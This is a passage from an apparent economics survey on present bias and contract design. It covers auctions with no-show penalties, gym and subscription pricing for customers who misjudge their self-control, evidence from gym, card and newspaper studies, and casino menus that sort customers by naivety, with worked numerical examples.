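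A sophisticated agent can also be too biased to take part. If an agent with β = 0.1, a cost of 6 and a later benefit of 10 can attend only half the time, it needs a penalty of 5 to make it attend but expects to lose from any penalty above 4, so it bids 0. Ma and colleagues point out that an organizer could still attract such an agent by paying it up front. Here, a payment of 0.5 with a penalty of 5 would be just enough, and the organizer would still collect 2 on average. The two-bid mechanism does not make such payments.

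### Naive winners

By the theorem, the bid is optimal according to the agent's own forecast. The true β does not enter that forecast and takes effect only after bidding ends.

A naive agent with the same values as the sophisticated one in the running example believes it will attend whenever it can, with or without a penalty. It bids 16, like the others, and sees no reason to raise its penalty above the floor. The outcome depends on its rivals. The table shows four agents, each with a cost of 6, a benefit of 10 and an 80 per cent chance of being able to attend, when the floor is 0.2.

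| Agent | β | β̂ | Penalty it chooses | Attends when able | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | Yes | 3.16 |
| Sophisticated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes | 3.00 |
| Partially naive | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | No | −0.50 |
| Naive | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | No | −0.20 |

The partially naive agent does worst. It knows it needs an incentive to attend, so it raises its penalty, but only to 0.5, which it thinks is enough. It then pays a larger penalty for the same absence. If the penalty floor were 5, all four agents would attend when able and expect to gain 2.2.

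Naive agents therefore depend on competition to set a penalty floor high enough for them. A naive agent would see no use for a voluntary penalty on its own, but it accepts one that comes with the place because it does not expect to pay it often. If there are no more agents than places, there is no losing bid, so the floor is zero and the mechanism does not help naive agents.

Competition can also set the penalty too low. Ma and colleagues give an example with a strongly biased naive agent, who has β = 0.2, a cost of 5, a later benefit of 7.5 and an 80 per cent chance of being able to attend. Its rival is time-consistent and would gain 15 from attending, but can attend only one time in six. The naive agent bids 10 and the rival bids 3, so the naive agent wins with a penalty of 3. Because it would need a penalty of 3.5 to make it attend, it always pays the 3 and leaves the place empty. The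 ordinary auction would have given the place to the rival, for an average welfare of 2.5. A minimum fee of 3.5 would have solved the problem, but the organizer would have to know the naive agent's β to set it.

Because of this weakness, the two-bid mechanism has no guarantee about use for present-biased agents comparable to the one for time-consistent agents. Even when no agents are naive, the ordinary auction sometimes leads to more use of a place. In another example, a sophisticated agent with β = 0.2 beats a time-consistent rival and uses the place half the time, whereas the rival would have used it 60 per cent of the time. Average welfare is still higher, at 5 compared with 3, because the winner gains more from each visit.

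### Simulations

Because the mechanism can do better or worse than the ordinary auction in particular cases, Ma and colleagues compared them on random populations, with five places and between 2 and 30 agents. They drew each agent's average cost of attending uniformly between 0 and 20, and the actual cost from an exponential distribution with that average. They drew the later benefit uniformly between 0 and the agent's average cost, and β uniformly between 0 and 1.

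The simulations compared the two-bid mechanism with the ordinary auction, in which each winner pays the highest losing bid whether or not it attends, and with first-come-first-served booking under fixed no-show penalties of 0, 2.5 and 5. For each number of agents, the results are averages over 100,000 random populations.

With few agents and no shortage of places, the two-bid mechanism, the auction and free booking gave similar results, because all three then hand out places without charge. As the number of agents grew, the two-bid mechanism produced higher welfare and substantially higher use of places than the auction, for both naive and sophisticated populations. The results for partially naive agents fell in between. A large fixed penalty beat the auction when many agents competed, but left places unbooked when few did.

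When every agent was time-consistent, the two-bid mechanism produced slightly lower welfare than the auction, which is optimal for such agents, but it still led to greater use of the places.

To see who benefits, Ma and colleagues used 30 agents with values of β from 1/30 to 1 and averaged over a million populations. If all the agents are naive, they bid as if unbiased, so each is equally likely to win a place. The most biased agents had much higher welfare under the two-bid mechanism than under the auction, and the least biased had slightly lower welfare.

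An agent with the simulation's average values (a mean cost of 10 and a later benefit of 5) illustrates the reason. If naive, this agent would accept a penalty of up to about 1.9. The table applies the model's formulas to a penalty of 1.5.

| β | Chance of attending, no penalty | Chance of attending, penalty 1.5 | Welfare, no penalty | Welfare, penalty 1.5 | Agent's own gain after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
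| 1 | 39% | 48% | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 33% | 0.84 | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 18% | 0.23 | 0.73 | −0.50 |

The penalty raises welfare most for the agent with β = 0.1 and slightly overcorrects the one with no bias. Ma and colleagues count a penalty as a transfer from the agent to the organizer, not as a loss, so welfare can rise while the agent ends up worse off, as the last column shows. The naive agent with β = 0.1 attends more often than it would without a penalty, but it still misses most sessions and pays each time. The claim that the mechanism is fairer to biased people refers to the value they get from using places, before subtracting what they pay for the ones they miss. An auction also takes money from biased agents, since the winner pays even when it never turns up.

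For sophisticated agents, the gap between more and less biased people narrows but does not close. Under the auction, the most biased get almost no welfare, because they know they would rarely attend and so bid little. The two-bid mechanism helps them considerably, though they still bid less than others and win less often. In another test, all 30 agents had β = 0.5 but differed in how well they knew it. The more self-aware agents bid lower, so they used places less and created less welfare, but they were slightly better off themselves because they avoided some of the penalties.

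These simulations are weaker evidence about the second bid than they seem. In the exponential model, no agent raises its penalty above the floor. The costs are so spread out that a slightly larger penalty would change an agent's decision on very few days, but the agent would have to pay it every day it stays away. All the gains over the auction therefore come from the bidding on penalties and the floor it sets. The same is true when costs are uniformly distributed. Ma and colleagues found similar patterns in a third set of simulations, where each agent has a fixed cost and some chance of being unable to attend, as in the running example. There the second bid can matter, but only to agents who know something about their bias.

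### What the model leaves out

The attendance condition assumes that the agent feels the penalty immediately. O'Donoghue and Rabin's caution about money implies that a person with savings or a credit card may feel it only later. β then discounts the penalty as well as the benefit, so the agent in the running example attends only if 6 ≤ 0.5 × (10 + z), which requires a penalty of 2 instead of 1. The argument for bidding one's true maximum still works, but naive agents need a higher minimum penalty to get them to show up.

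Social pressure, like a fee, can push people to attend. In *Appointments* (2021), a field study of HIV testing, offering men an appointment raised testing rates more than financial commitment devices did, apparently because they felt social pressure to turn up. An agent who would be embarrassed to miss a booking already faces a penalty, even if the organizer charges nothing.

No-shows do not prove that people are biased, since a time-consistent person with uncertain plans will also book places and miss some. The mechanism works without separating the two causes, but its welfare advantage over the ordinary auction depends on bias or on a benefit to others. Ma and colleagues suggested field studies at places such as exercise studios to measure how much each cause contributes. They also left open what happens when people arrive at different times and the organizer can reassign a place that someone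 gives up. This matters in practice because much of Turnstyle's problem was late cancellation.

There seems to be little later work on auctions or assignment with present-biased bidders. Ma and colleagues described their paper as the first study of assigning resources when agents are both uncertain and present-biased, and its closest successors are about contests. Saraf and colleagues study races in which nobody has to decide who may take part. *Chasing Contests* (2024) models a present-biased leader pursued by an unbiased rival. Neither paper addresses how to divide scarce places among people who may not use them.

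## Gym memberships and subscriptions: pricing for customers who misjudge themselves

Most gyms charge a monthly fee and nothing for each visit. Members pay the fee whether or not they come, so it gives them no extra reason to go, unlike a no-show penalty, which people pay only when they stay away. In 2004, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier showed why a profit-maximising gym would still offer present-biased customers this kind of contract. A low price per visit helps customers who know about their bias keep to their plans. Customers who don't know about it will pay a high fee to get the low price, because they overestimate how often they will go.

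### The best fee and the best price

A two-part tariff consists of a fixed fee L and a charge p for each use. The customer signs in period 0. In period 1 they pay L, learn the effort c that a visit would take that day, and decide whether to go. If they go, they exert that effort and pay p, then receive a benefit w in period 2. Each visit costs the gym a. F(x) is the probability that c is at most x, and the density f(x) measures how common values of c near x are.

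On the day, the customer goes if c + p ≤ βδw, so their true cut-off for effort cost is T = βδw − p. When they sign, they expect the cut-off to be E = β̂δw − p. Because everything is still in the future then, they value a visit with effort cost c at δw − p − c.

If the customer's alternative is worth nothing, the gym can set L equal to the expected value, at signing, of all the visits the customer thinks they will make. Its profit is L plus p − a for each visit they really make, which adds up to

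∫₀ᵀ (δw − a − c) f(c) dc + ∫ from T to E of (δw − p − c) f(c) dc.

The integral up to T is the real surplus, the value of the visits that take place minus what they cost the customer and the gym. The integral from T to E is the fictitious surplus, which the customer pays for in advance but which comes from visits they will never make.

To find the best price, suppose the gym cuts p by a tiny amount ε.

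- The customer makes f(T)ε more visits, and the gym loses a − p on each.
- The gym collects ε less on each of the F(T) visits the customer makes, but can add ε to the fee for each of the F(E) visits they expect to make.
- The customer expects to make f(E)ε more visits. Each looks worth δw − p − E = (1 − β̂)δw at signing, and the gym can add that to the fee too.

At the best price, the gains and losses from a tiny cut cancel out, so

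p = a − (1 − β̂)δw · f(E)/f(T) − [F(E) − F(T)]/f(T).

The term with (1 − β̂) is the commitment value. Customers who expect to be biased will pay for a lower price per visit because it gets them to the gym more often. The term with F(E) − F(T) comes from customers overestimating their use and paying for a discount on visits they won't make. For a time-consistent customer both terms are zero, and the price equals marginal cost. Any bias pushes the price below marginal cost.

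For a sophisticated customer, only the commitment term remains, so p = a − (1 − β)δw. The customer then goes whenever the benefit exceeds the effort plus the gym's cost, just as a time-consistent person would at a price of a. The discount of (1 − β)δw equals the ideal no-show penalty in the reservation problem, because rewarding attendance and penalizing absence have the same effect on the decision.

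### An example

Let a visit bring a benefit of 10 and cost the gym 4, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1. Effort costs are uniform between 0 and 20.

| Customer | β̂ | Price per visit | Expected visits | Actual visits | Fee | Profit | Customer's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | 1 | 4 | 30% | 30% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | 0.7 | 1 | 30% | 30% | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Partially naive | 0.85 | 1 | 37.5% | 30% | 1.97 | 1.07 | −0.17 |
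| Naive | 1 | 1 | 45% | 30% | 2.025 | 1.125 | −0.225 |

All the biased customers pay 1 per visit and go when the effort is 6 or less. The sophisticated customer values those visits at 1.80 after the per-visit charges, and pays a fee of 1.80. The naive customer expects to go whenever the effort is below 9, so they pay a fee of 2.025 for visits that turn out to be worth 1.80. The gym loses 3 on each visit, or 0.90 per customer on average, and recovers this through the fee.

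Because effort costs are uniformly distributed in this example, naivety transfers money from the customer to the gym without changing the optimal price per visit. Cost intervals of equal length are equally likely, so changing the price p shifts which visits the customer wrongly expects to make, but not how many there are or how much they seem to be worth. The fictitious surplus is therefore 0.225 at any moderate price, and the gym chooses p to maximize the real surplus. If it charged the naive customer 4 per visit, they would go only half as often, and profit would fall to 0.90.

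With other distributions of effort costs, the gym distorts use to increase the fictitious surplus. Suppose effort costs up to 7 are as common as before, costs between 7 and 13.5 are twice as common as before, and higher ones never occur. The naive customer imagines making many visits on those harder days. The gym does best by charging a fee of 2.725 and nothing per visit. The customer expects to go 65 per cent of the time but goes only 35 per cent, including on days when the effort is between 6 and 7 and the visit costs more than it is worth. The gym earns 1.325, which is 0.425 more than it could earn from a sophisticated customer, while the naive customer loses 0.45. The difference of 0.025 is the surplus wasted on the visits that cost more than they are worth.

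The distortion can also go the other way. If costs above 7 are half as common as in the original example, the best price is about 1.67, and the naive customer skips some worthwhile visits.

Present bias therefore hurts customers in this model only if they misjudge it. Sophisticated and time-consistent customers end up equally well off, and the gym earns the same from both. This assumes that the gym knows how naive each customer is. If it charged everyone 2.025, it would lose its sophisticated customers. Casinos and other firms handle this problem by offering several contracts at once.

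### Goods that people regret later

Cigarettes, gambling and credit-card spending bring pleasure now and harm later, so the benefit w is negative and the result reverses. If each use does harm h in period 2, the best price for a sophisticated customer is a + (1 − β)δh, above marginal cost. Suppose the pleasure is uniform between 0 and 20, the later harm is 10, and a and β are as before. The firm charges 7, and the customer buys only when the pleasure is at least 14, the sum of the harm and the firm's cost. A naive customer makes the same purchases at the same price, but also pays a fee of 0.225 because they expect to buy half as often as they do.

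Kőszegi (2005), in *On the Feasibility of Market Solutions to Self-Control Problems*, estimated how large the adjustment (1 − β)δh would be in practice. With β between 0.6 and 0.9, a pack of cigarettes should cost $3 to $12 more than its marginal cost, counting only the risk of dying from smoking. For exercise, the ideal subsidy is $2.50 to $10 per half-hour session. If a visit costs the gym less than the subsidy, the best price would be negative. Paying people to visit would probably attract some who sign in and leave without exercising, which may be one reason gym prices don't go below zero.

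### What competition changes

Suppose several gyms compete to sign a customer. Each offers the contract that looks best to the customer among those that cover the gym's costs. That contract maximises the same sum of real and fictitious surplus as before, so the price per visit does not change, but the fee falls. In the original example, the fee drops to 0.90, just enough to cover the gym's loss on visits. Naive and sophisticated customers then both gain 0.90, so competition eliminates the transfer. In the uneven example, visits are still free under competition, so the waste remains and the naive customer gains 0.875 instead of 0.90.

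Kőszegi showed that this fairly benign result depends on customers buying only from the firm they signed with. If they can also buy elsewhere, a gym can keep its discount, because no rival will undercut a price that is already below cost, but rivals will undercut a high price on a harmful good. In the cigarette example, the customer signs up to pay 7 so that they will smoke less, but when a craving comes they can buy from another shop at 4. They then buy whenever the pleasure is at least 11, which is 45 per cent of the time instead of 30 per cent. A government tax avoids this problem because it applies to every seller.

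The result also depends on firms using only a fee and a price per use. With more complicated contracts, a firm can offer a customer exactly the restrained plan they want, at a slightly lower total price than its rivals, and add an option to pay a penalty and consume more. A customer who is even slightly too optimistic about their self-control signs up expecting to follow the restrained plan, but ends up paying the penalty and consuming more. The firm profits most by setting the larger amount equal to what the customer would have bought without a contract, so the customer gets no help with self-control.

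### Why firms make cancelling hard

DellaVigna and Malmendier's 2004 paper also covers contracts that renew unless the customer cancels. A simplified version shows how a firm can use them to profit from slight naivety. The customer signs up in period 0 for an introductory month. They can cancel in period 1, which takes effort k. If they don't, the contract renews and they pay a fee L₂ in period 2 for a service they no longer want, which costs the firm nothing to provide.

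With δ = 1, the customer cancels if k ≤ βL₂ and expects to cancel if k ≤ β̂L₂. Let k = 7, β = 0.7 and β̂ = 0.75, so the customer cancels only if L₂ is at least 10 but expects to cancel if it is at least 9.33. The firm sets L₂ at 9.90. When signing, the customer expects to make the effort of cancelling, so the firm has to lower the introductory fee by 7 to persuade them to sign. It then collects 9.90 because the customer doesn't cancel, for a net gain of 2.90.

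A sophisticated customer knows they will pay the 9.90 and demands an equal discount, so the firm gains nothing. A completely naive customer signs on the same terms as the slightly naive one, and the firm again gains 2.90. The most the firm can gain here is k(1 − β)/β for any β̂ above β, whereas in the two-part tariff the gain from naivety shrinks to zero as β̂ approaches β. This maximum rises with k, so the firm has a reason to make cancelling more difficult. It also has a reason to charge little at first and more later.

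This scheme depends on automatic renewal. If customers had to renew to stay, procrastination would end memberships instead of prolonging them, which would hurt the firm.

Time-consistent customers make the scheme risky because they accept the introductory discount of 7 and then cancel, so the firm loses 7 on each. If it offers everyone the same terms, it needs about 71 per cent of subscribers to be naive to break even. The fee must also fall within a narrow range. If cancellation costs vary a lot between customers, a single fee works on few slightly naive customers, though it can still work on many very naive ones.

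If the contract renews every month, cancelling is like sending Akerlof's package. A naive customer puts it off each month if the fee is below (1/β − 1)k, which is 3 in this example, and may keep paying indefinitely.

### What gym members did

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier studied the attendance and payments of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England between 1997 and 2001. At the two larger clubs, the standard monthly contract cost $70 to $85 and renewed automatically. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired at the end of the year. Neither contract had a fee per visit. Customers could also pay $12 for a single visit or $100 for ten.

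A time-consistent customer with accurate expectations would choose the monthly contract only if they went often enough to pay less than the $10 a visit charged with a ten-visit pass. Members who paid the full monthly price, without an employer's subsidy, went 4.36 times a month on average in their first six months and paid $17.27 per visit. Eighty per cent of them would have spent less with ten-visit passes. Over a whole membership, the average monthly member spent $1,423, which was $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes. Members who began with an annual contract paid $15.22 per visit in their first year, but over a whole membership they did no worse on average than they would have with passes, because their contract expired automatically.

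Under-recorded visits are unlikely to explain these results, because staff swiped each member's card during the workout and the clubs reported attendance to the employers that subsidised some members.

DellaVigna and Malmendier compared several explanations for their findings. The table shows which findings fit customers who forget to cancel, customers who know their present bias, and customers who underestimate it.

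| Finding | Forgetting | Known bias | Underestimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly members pay $17.27 per visit when passes cost $10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gym-goers predict 9.50 visits a month; members make 4.17 | No | No | Yes |
| Members cancel 2.31 full months after their last visit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Monthly members are 17 per cent more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year | Yes | No | Yes |
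| Members who pay more per visit also take longer to cancel | No | No | Yes |

Customers who know their bias could still end up with a high price per visit, because they might choose a flat fee as a commitment device that makes each visit free. Awareness of the bias doesn't explain the prediction of 9.50 visits, however. That prediction is direct evidence of overconfidence, but it comes from a small survey. DellaVigna and Malmendier interviewed 48 people in a shopping mall and asked those who used a gym how often they expected to go the next month. They compared the answers with the attendance of a different group of people, the members of the three clubs.

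Underestimated bias fits every row, but people may instead be overestimating how efficient they will be in future, which would fit too. For example, they may think work will be less busy next month and leave them time to exercise. The pricing theory requires only that customers overestimate their use, so it would work similarly in either case. The gym data therefore support the theory's account of fees better than they support present bias as the cause of the overestimation.

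The delay in cancelling is hard to attribute to procrastination because these clubs had a monthly deadline. Anyone who cancelled before the 10th avoided the whole of the next month's $80 fee, and anyone who cancelled later had to pay it. On the last day before the cut-off, a naive member with β = 0.7 who wanted to leave would put it off only if writing a note or stopping at the front desk felt at least as bad as losing about $187. If the fee had instead built up daily, at about $2.70 a day, the same member would have put off cancelling if it felt worse than losing about $6. Members who paid for more than two months without going had probably forgotten, or still expected to start going again.

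### What subscribers did

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses payment-card records to study ten large subscription services in the United States. When a card expires or goes missing, the subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details to keep a subscription that would otherwise have renewed automatically. In the two months around a replacement, services lost about 8 per cent of their original subscribers a month, compared with 2 per cent in other months. Spending on groceries and petrol on the same accounts recovered fully after the replacement, so people had not just moved their spending to another card.

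Einav and colleagues fitted two models to these cancellations. In the inattention model, subscribers consider whether to cancel only in some months. They did so in 18 per cent of months on average, with services ranging from about 4 to 50 per cent. Inertia raised sellers' revenue by an average of 87 per cent over what fully attentive subscribers would have paid, though the increase was 14 per cent at one service and 230 per cent at another. In the other model, subscribers are always attentive but face switching costs, and inertia raised revenue by 120 per cent.

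These estimates take the people who signed up as given, whereas Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, observed people before they signed up. In 2018 they randomly assigned trial offers to 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper. The trials lasted two or four weeks and were free or cost €0.99. Half of the offer types renewed automatically into a paid subscription, while the rest ended unless the reader chose to continue. After the trial, every subscription cost €19.99 a month for two months, then €34.99 a month. To cancel, subscribers had to contact the publisher by phone, by letter or online.

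Automatic renewal brought in more money from those who accepted it. In several of the months after the trial, readers in the automatic-renewal groups were subscribed for 20 to 38 per cent more days than those in the other groups. Those who had become paying subscribers made little use of the newspaper, and Miller and colleagues estimated that they had an 85 per cent chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer wanted. At that rate, an unwanted subscription lasts nearly six extra months on average.

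But automatic renewal also put readers off. Subscriptions during the trial period were 35 per cent lower, and 23 per cent fewer people ever subscribed over the whole period, including 20 months after the trial. By the end, the groups with automatic renewal were spending fewer days subscribed than the others. Cumulative revenue from these groups was still about 2.5 cents per reader higher, but from month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

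Miller and colleagues estimated that 83 to 92 per cent of the people prone to inertia knew it and took it into account. That leaves 4 to 11 per cent of all readers who were both inert and unaware of it. A study of only the readers who accepted a trial would have overstated how common unaware readers were, because automatic renewal attracted them disproportionately. The gym and card data have the same selection problem.

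The newspaper experiment therefore counts against the simple version of the theory, in which firms routinely profit because most customers misjudge themselves. It fits the version with mixed customers, where the introductory discount has to compensate people who foresee their inertia. However, Miller and colleagues excluded partial naivety from their model and had to class each inert reader as fully aware or fully unaware, so someone who expected some inertia but too little might count as sophisticated. Their model also allows for readers who dislike the offer and think less of the newspaper for making it, and that reaction is hard to distinguish from foresight.

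### Forgetting or putting it off

Inattention explains much of the subscription evidence without present bias. The card data cannot separate inattention from switching costs, but Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, partly because the few studies that compare the two directly suggest this. Miller and colleagues also found most support for inattention, although their estimated 85 per cent chance of inaction would include any procrastination.

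Firms can profit from customers' forgetting, much as they can from procrastination. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) presents a theory of subscription contracts for customers with limited attention. Most people can judge a music streaming service within a few days, yet trials of 30 or 60 days are common. A longer trial may help people learn whether they like the service, but it also gives them more time to forget that they will have to pay.

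Forgetting explains automatic renewal and back-loaded fees, but not why customers choose a flat fee when paying per visit would be cheaper from the first month, or why they predict more than twice as many visits as members make. Those facts support the two-part tariff model, in which customers overestimate their use. Present bias is one of several possible causes of how customers renew and cancel, and probably not the main one.

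Making cancellation easier reduces k, and with it the firm's gain from procrastination, but it doesn't help someone who has forgotten the subscription. A periodic prompt that ends the subscription unless the customer chooses to continue would help both procrastinators and customers who forget. Einav and colleagues estimated that requiring such a choice every six months would cut the extra revenue from inertia by 45 per cent in the inattention model and 48 per cent in the switching-cost model, assuming that prices and sign-ups stayed the same.

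United States rules mostly address how easily customers can cancel. A federal appeals court struck down the Federal Trade Commission's "click-to-cancel" rule in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis, and the agency started again in March 2026 by asking for public comments (McDermott, *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule*, 2026). From 1 October 2026, a New York City rule requires businesses to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026).

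## Casino offers and menus that sort customers by self-knowledge

The gym in the previous section knew how naive each customer was. *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) shows that a monopolist without that knowledge should offer several contracts, so that customers sort themselves by how well they foresee their own behaviour.

### One change of taste, many forecasts

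In the model, a customer signs a contract in period 1 and chooses an action a, such as how long to gamble, in period 2. The customer values the action at u(a) when signing and at v(a) when choosing. Present bias can cause this change, and so can getting hooked. The seller knows that every customer's tastes will change from u to v, but a customer of type θ believes that their own will stay at u with probability θ. A sophisticated customer has θ = 0 and a naive one has θ = 1.

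A customer with θ between 0 and 1 knows exactly what their new tastes would be but isn't sure their tastes will change, whereas a partially naive customer in the β̂ sense is sure of some change but underestimates it.

A contract sets a price t(a) for every action. The customer expects to choose one action, a^u, if their tastes stay the same, and another, a^v, if they change. At signing, they value the contract at

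θ[u(a^u) − t(a^u)] + (1 − θ)[u(a^v) − t(a^v)].

Both terms use u, because the customer judges the future by today's tastes. The seller is sure that the customer will choose a^v, so a^v is the real action and a^u the imaginary one. The seller can put a prohibitive price on everything else. Its problem is therefore to choose two actions and two prices for each type, subject to four constraints:

- **Participation:** each type values its contract at zero or more, the value of refusing.
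- **Self-selection:** no type prefers a contract meant for another type.
- **Imaginary choice:** a^u is the best action in the contract for someone with tastes u.
- **Real choice:** a^v is the best action in the contract for someone with tastes v.

The first two constraints appear in any theory of selling to customers with hidden characteristics. The other two ensure that the customer would choose a^u under the old tastes and a^v under the new ones. There is no participation constraint in period 2, so a customer who regrets signing still has to pay.

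### Free games at the casino

Eliaz and Spiegler imagine a visitor who wants to play a slot machine once and would pay at most $6 for it. After the first game, the visitor will be willing to pay up to $5 for each of ten more. The casino offers a standard fare of $6 a game and a promotion in which the first game is free and ten more cost $49.99.

A naive visitor expects to play only once under either offer. The standard price is $6 for a game worth $6, while the same game seems to be free under the promotion, so the visitor takes the promotion. After the free game, the visitor values the ten other games at $50 and pays $49.99 for them.

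A sophisticated visitor foresees this. At signing, the ten extra games are worth nothing to them, so the promotion charges $49.99 for something worth $6, and they choose the standard fare. After one game, another costs $6 and is worth only $5, so the high price per game acts as a commitment device and they stop as planned. The casino collects $6 from the sophisticated visitor and $49.99 from the naive one.

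A time-consistent visitor, whose tastes stay the same, would take the promotion, play the free game and leave without paying. The offer makes sense only because the casino expects few such visitors.

The casino in Eliaz and Spiegler's example could extract more from a completely naive visitor, although they say that it extracts the most it can from each type. Such a visitor would still prefer the promotion if the first game cost $5.99, and would end up paying $55.98. Making the first game free also attracts people who are not completely naive. A visitor of type θ accepts the promotion if 6 is more than (1 − θ) × 49.99, so θ must be above 0.88. If the first game cost $5.99, only visitors who were almost certain of their self-control would accept.

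### The best menu when self-knowledge varies

In another of Eliaz and Spiegler's examples, customer types are spread evenly from θ = 0 to θ = 1. Scaled up to dollars, a modest session is worth $40 at signing and $20 once the customer is gambling, while staying all night is worth nothing at signing and $40 then. Serving customers costs the casino nothing, and a customer who signs must pay for at least the modest session.

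The casino's best menu has two contracts. The standard contract charges $40 for a modest session and a prohibitive amount for more. The players' club charges $30 for a modest session and $50 for the whole night. Members expect to gain $10. Once they are gambling, staying all night is worth exactly the extra $20 to them, so a tiny discount is enough to keep them there.

To see where the casino should draw the line, suppose it wants everyone above some cutoff θ to join the club. The night must cost no more than $20 above the modest session, or members will go home early. If the modest session costs x, a customer at the cutoff is just willing to join when

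θ(40 − x) = (1 − θ)(x + 20),

which makes the price of the night, x + 20, equal to 60θ. A share 1 − θ of customers joins and pays 60θ each, and the rest pay $40. The average take is 60θ(1 − θ) + 40θ, which is highest at θ = 5/6. The club then charges $50, and the casino earns $41.67 per customer, compared with $40 from the standard contract alone.

Eliaz and Spiegler proved that the best menu always has this form under a standard condition on how types are distributed. Customers with θ below a cutoff all choose the same commitment contract. It leads to the action that maximises u(a) − c(a), where c(a) is the seller's cost, and charges exactly u(a) for it. Customers above the cutoff choose exploitative contracts, which charge more for the real action than it was worth to them at signing. The seller's profit never falls as θ rises. The most naive customers end up with the action that maximises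 v(a) − c(a), as if their period-1 tastes did not count. If u and v are curved, the seller may offer a series of clubs with different terms.

Exploitation is not always worthwhile, so the menu includes an exploitative contract only if the largest value of v − c plus the largest value of u − v exceeds the largest value of u − c. The casino example meets this condition, since 40 + 20 exceeds 40. The cutoff is always above zero, so some fairly sophisticated customers always avoid exploitation.

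### Why the seller turns nobody away

When a seller can't tell its customers apart, serving the least profitable ones is usually costly. If an airline offers cheap seats, business travellers may buy them, so the airline has to cut the business fare, make the cheap seats less pleasant or stop selling them.

The casino's commitment contract doesn't create this problem. It allows only one action, and every customer values that action by the same tastes, u, whatever their θ. A naive customer therefore sees a session worth $40 for $40, which is no better than staying at home. The casino doesn't have to pay naive customers to stay away from this contract, so it can offer the contract to everyone else at no extra cost. It excludes no one as long as some action is worth more at signing than it costs to provide.

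The casino earns less from naive customers because it can't tell who they are. If it knew that a customer was completely naive, it could charge $40 for the modest session and $60 for the night. It charges $50 because it also wants customers with θ = 5/6 to join.

### Why the bets stay small

An exploitative contract is a bet about the customer's future tastes. If the two sides could write a contract on the tastes themselves, a confident customer and a confident seller would agree to unlimited stakes. But a court can check only what the customer does, so the stake can't exceed v(a^v) − v(a^u), which is how much more the night is worth than the modest session to someone with the new tastes ($20 here). If the casino charged $1,000 more for the night, customers would go home early even after their tastes had changed, and the casino would lose its bet.

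Customers whose tastes don't change make the bet riskier for the seller. They join the club, pay $30 and leave, but would have paid $40 under the standard contract. Eliaz and Spiegler show, for a simple case with two actions, that the possibility of such customers raises the cutoff, so fewer people are exploited.

### How much depends on the kind of naivety

In this model, customers who are only slightly naive are safe, because a customer who sees a 90 per cent chance of losing control gives the bad outcome 90 per cent weight. They may not be safe when naivety is measured by β̂. A customer who is sure that their bias will be 0.75, when it will be 0.7, gives the bad outcome no weight if the contract is designed to separate the two cases. In the cancellation example in the previous section, a firm earned as much from a slightly naive customer as from a completely naive one. Whether fairly sophisticated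 customers are protected therefore depends on whether they doubt themselves, and the theory doesn't establish which kind of naivety is more common.

The choice of which tastes to use in measuring welfare also matters more than usual, because it reverses which customers are better off. Measured by their tastes at signing, club members lose $50 and standard customers break even. Measured by their tastes at the gambling table, members lose $10 and standard customers lose $20.

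Real players' clubs give discounts on both modest and heavy gambling, as in the example, but Eliaz and Spiegler acknowledge that a club may simply be a loyalty scheme, like an airline's frequent-flyer programme. Some data support the commitment side of the menu. *Time-Inconsistent Preferences and Strategic Self-Control in Digital Content Consumption* studies a reading platform that sells monthly subscriptions and single chapters. Its estimates imply that a large group of price-sensitive readers willingly overpay for chapters to limit how much they will read. They also imply that dropping the pay-per-chapter option would hurt readers and lower the platform's profit, while dropping the subscription would hurt readers but raise profit.

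### Why two prices are not enough

Few firms ban every quantity except two, so Eliaz and Spiegler asked whether ordinary price schedules could have the same effect. They compared two-part tariffs like the gym's with three-part tariffs, in which the price per unit changes at some threshold.

Suppose a phone company pays $4 to supply each unit of data. After a customer has used a units, additional data is worth 8 − a dollars per unit under their tastes at signing and 12 − a dollars per unit under their later tastes. The efficient amount under the tastes at signing is four units, which are worth $24 in total under those tastes.

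A fee of $8, with a price of $4 per unit for the first four units and $8 after that, commits the customer to exactly four units under either set of tastes, and they pay $24. No single price can do this. At $4, the customer uses eight units under the later tastes. At $8, they use four under the later tastes but none under the original ones.

A two-part tariff would still work for a fully sophisticated customer, as in DellaVigna and Malmendier's model. The firm could charge $8 per unit and pay the customer $8 for signing. But every other customer would expect, with probability θ, to keep the $8 and use no data. The contract would then be worth more than zero to them, so the firm would have to offer naive customers something better to draw them away from it.

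The exploitative contract also needs a threshold, this time with the higher price first. The firm charges no fee, $20 per unit for the first two units and $4 per unit after that. At signing, a naive customer thinks no amount of data is worth buying at these prices and expects to pay nothing. Later, eight units cost $64 and are worth $64 to the customer, so a slight discount makes them buy all eight. At signing, they would have valued those units at only $32. The firm earns $32, compared with $16 from the best two-part tariff.

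Eliaz and Spiegler proved that, under fairly ordinary conditions, three-part tariffs can reproduce the best menu but two-part tariffs can't. The value of each additional unit must fall with use and always be higher under the later tastes. Using nothing must be worth the same under the earlier and later tastes, the seller's marginal cost must not fall, and the efficient amount must lie strictly between nothing and the maximum.

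### When customers' needs are hidden

The casino's commitment contract removes all choice, which suits a customer who knows in advance what will be best, but most people don't. Someone saving for retirement may need some of the money for a medical bill next year. People want to restrict their later selves, but they also know that useful information will arrive later. Kőszegi (2014), in *Behavioral Contract Theory*, describes this conflict as a new reason for screening.

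*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a sophisticated person who divides a sum between spending now and saving. The person learns how urgent current spending is only when the time comes, and nobody else can observe that urgency. In advance, the person may rule out some divisions, but no one can add payments or penalties.

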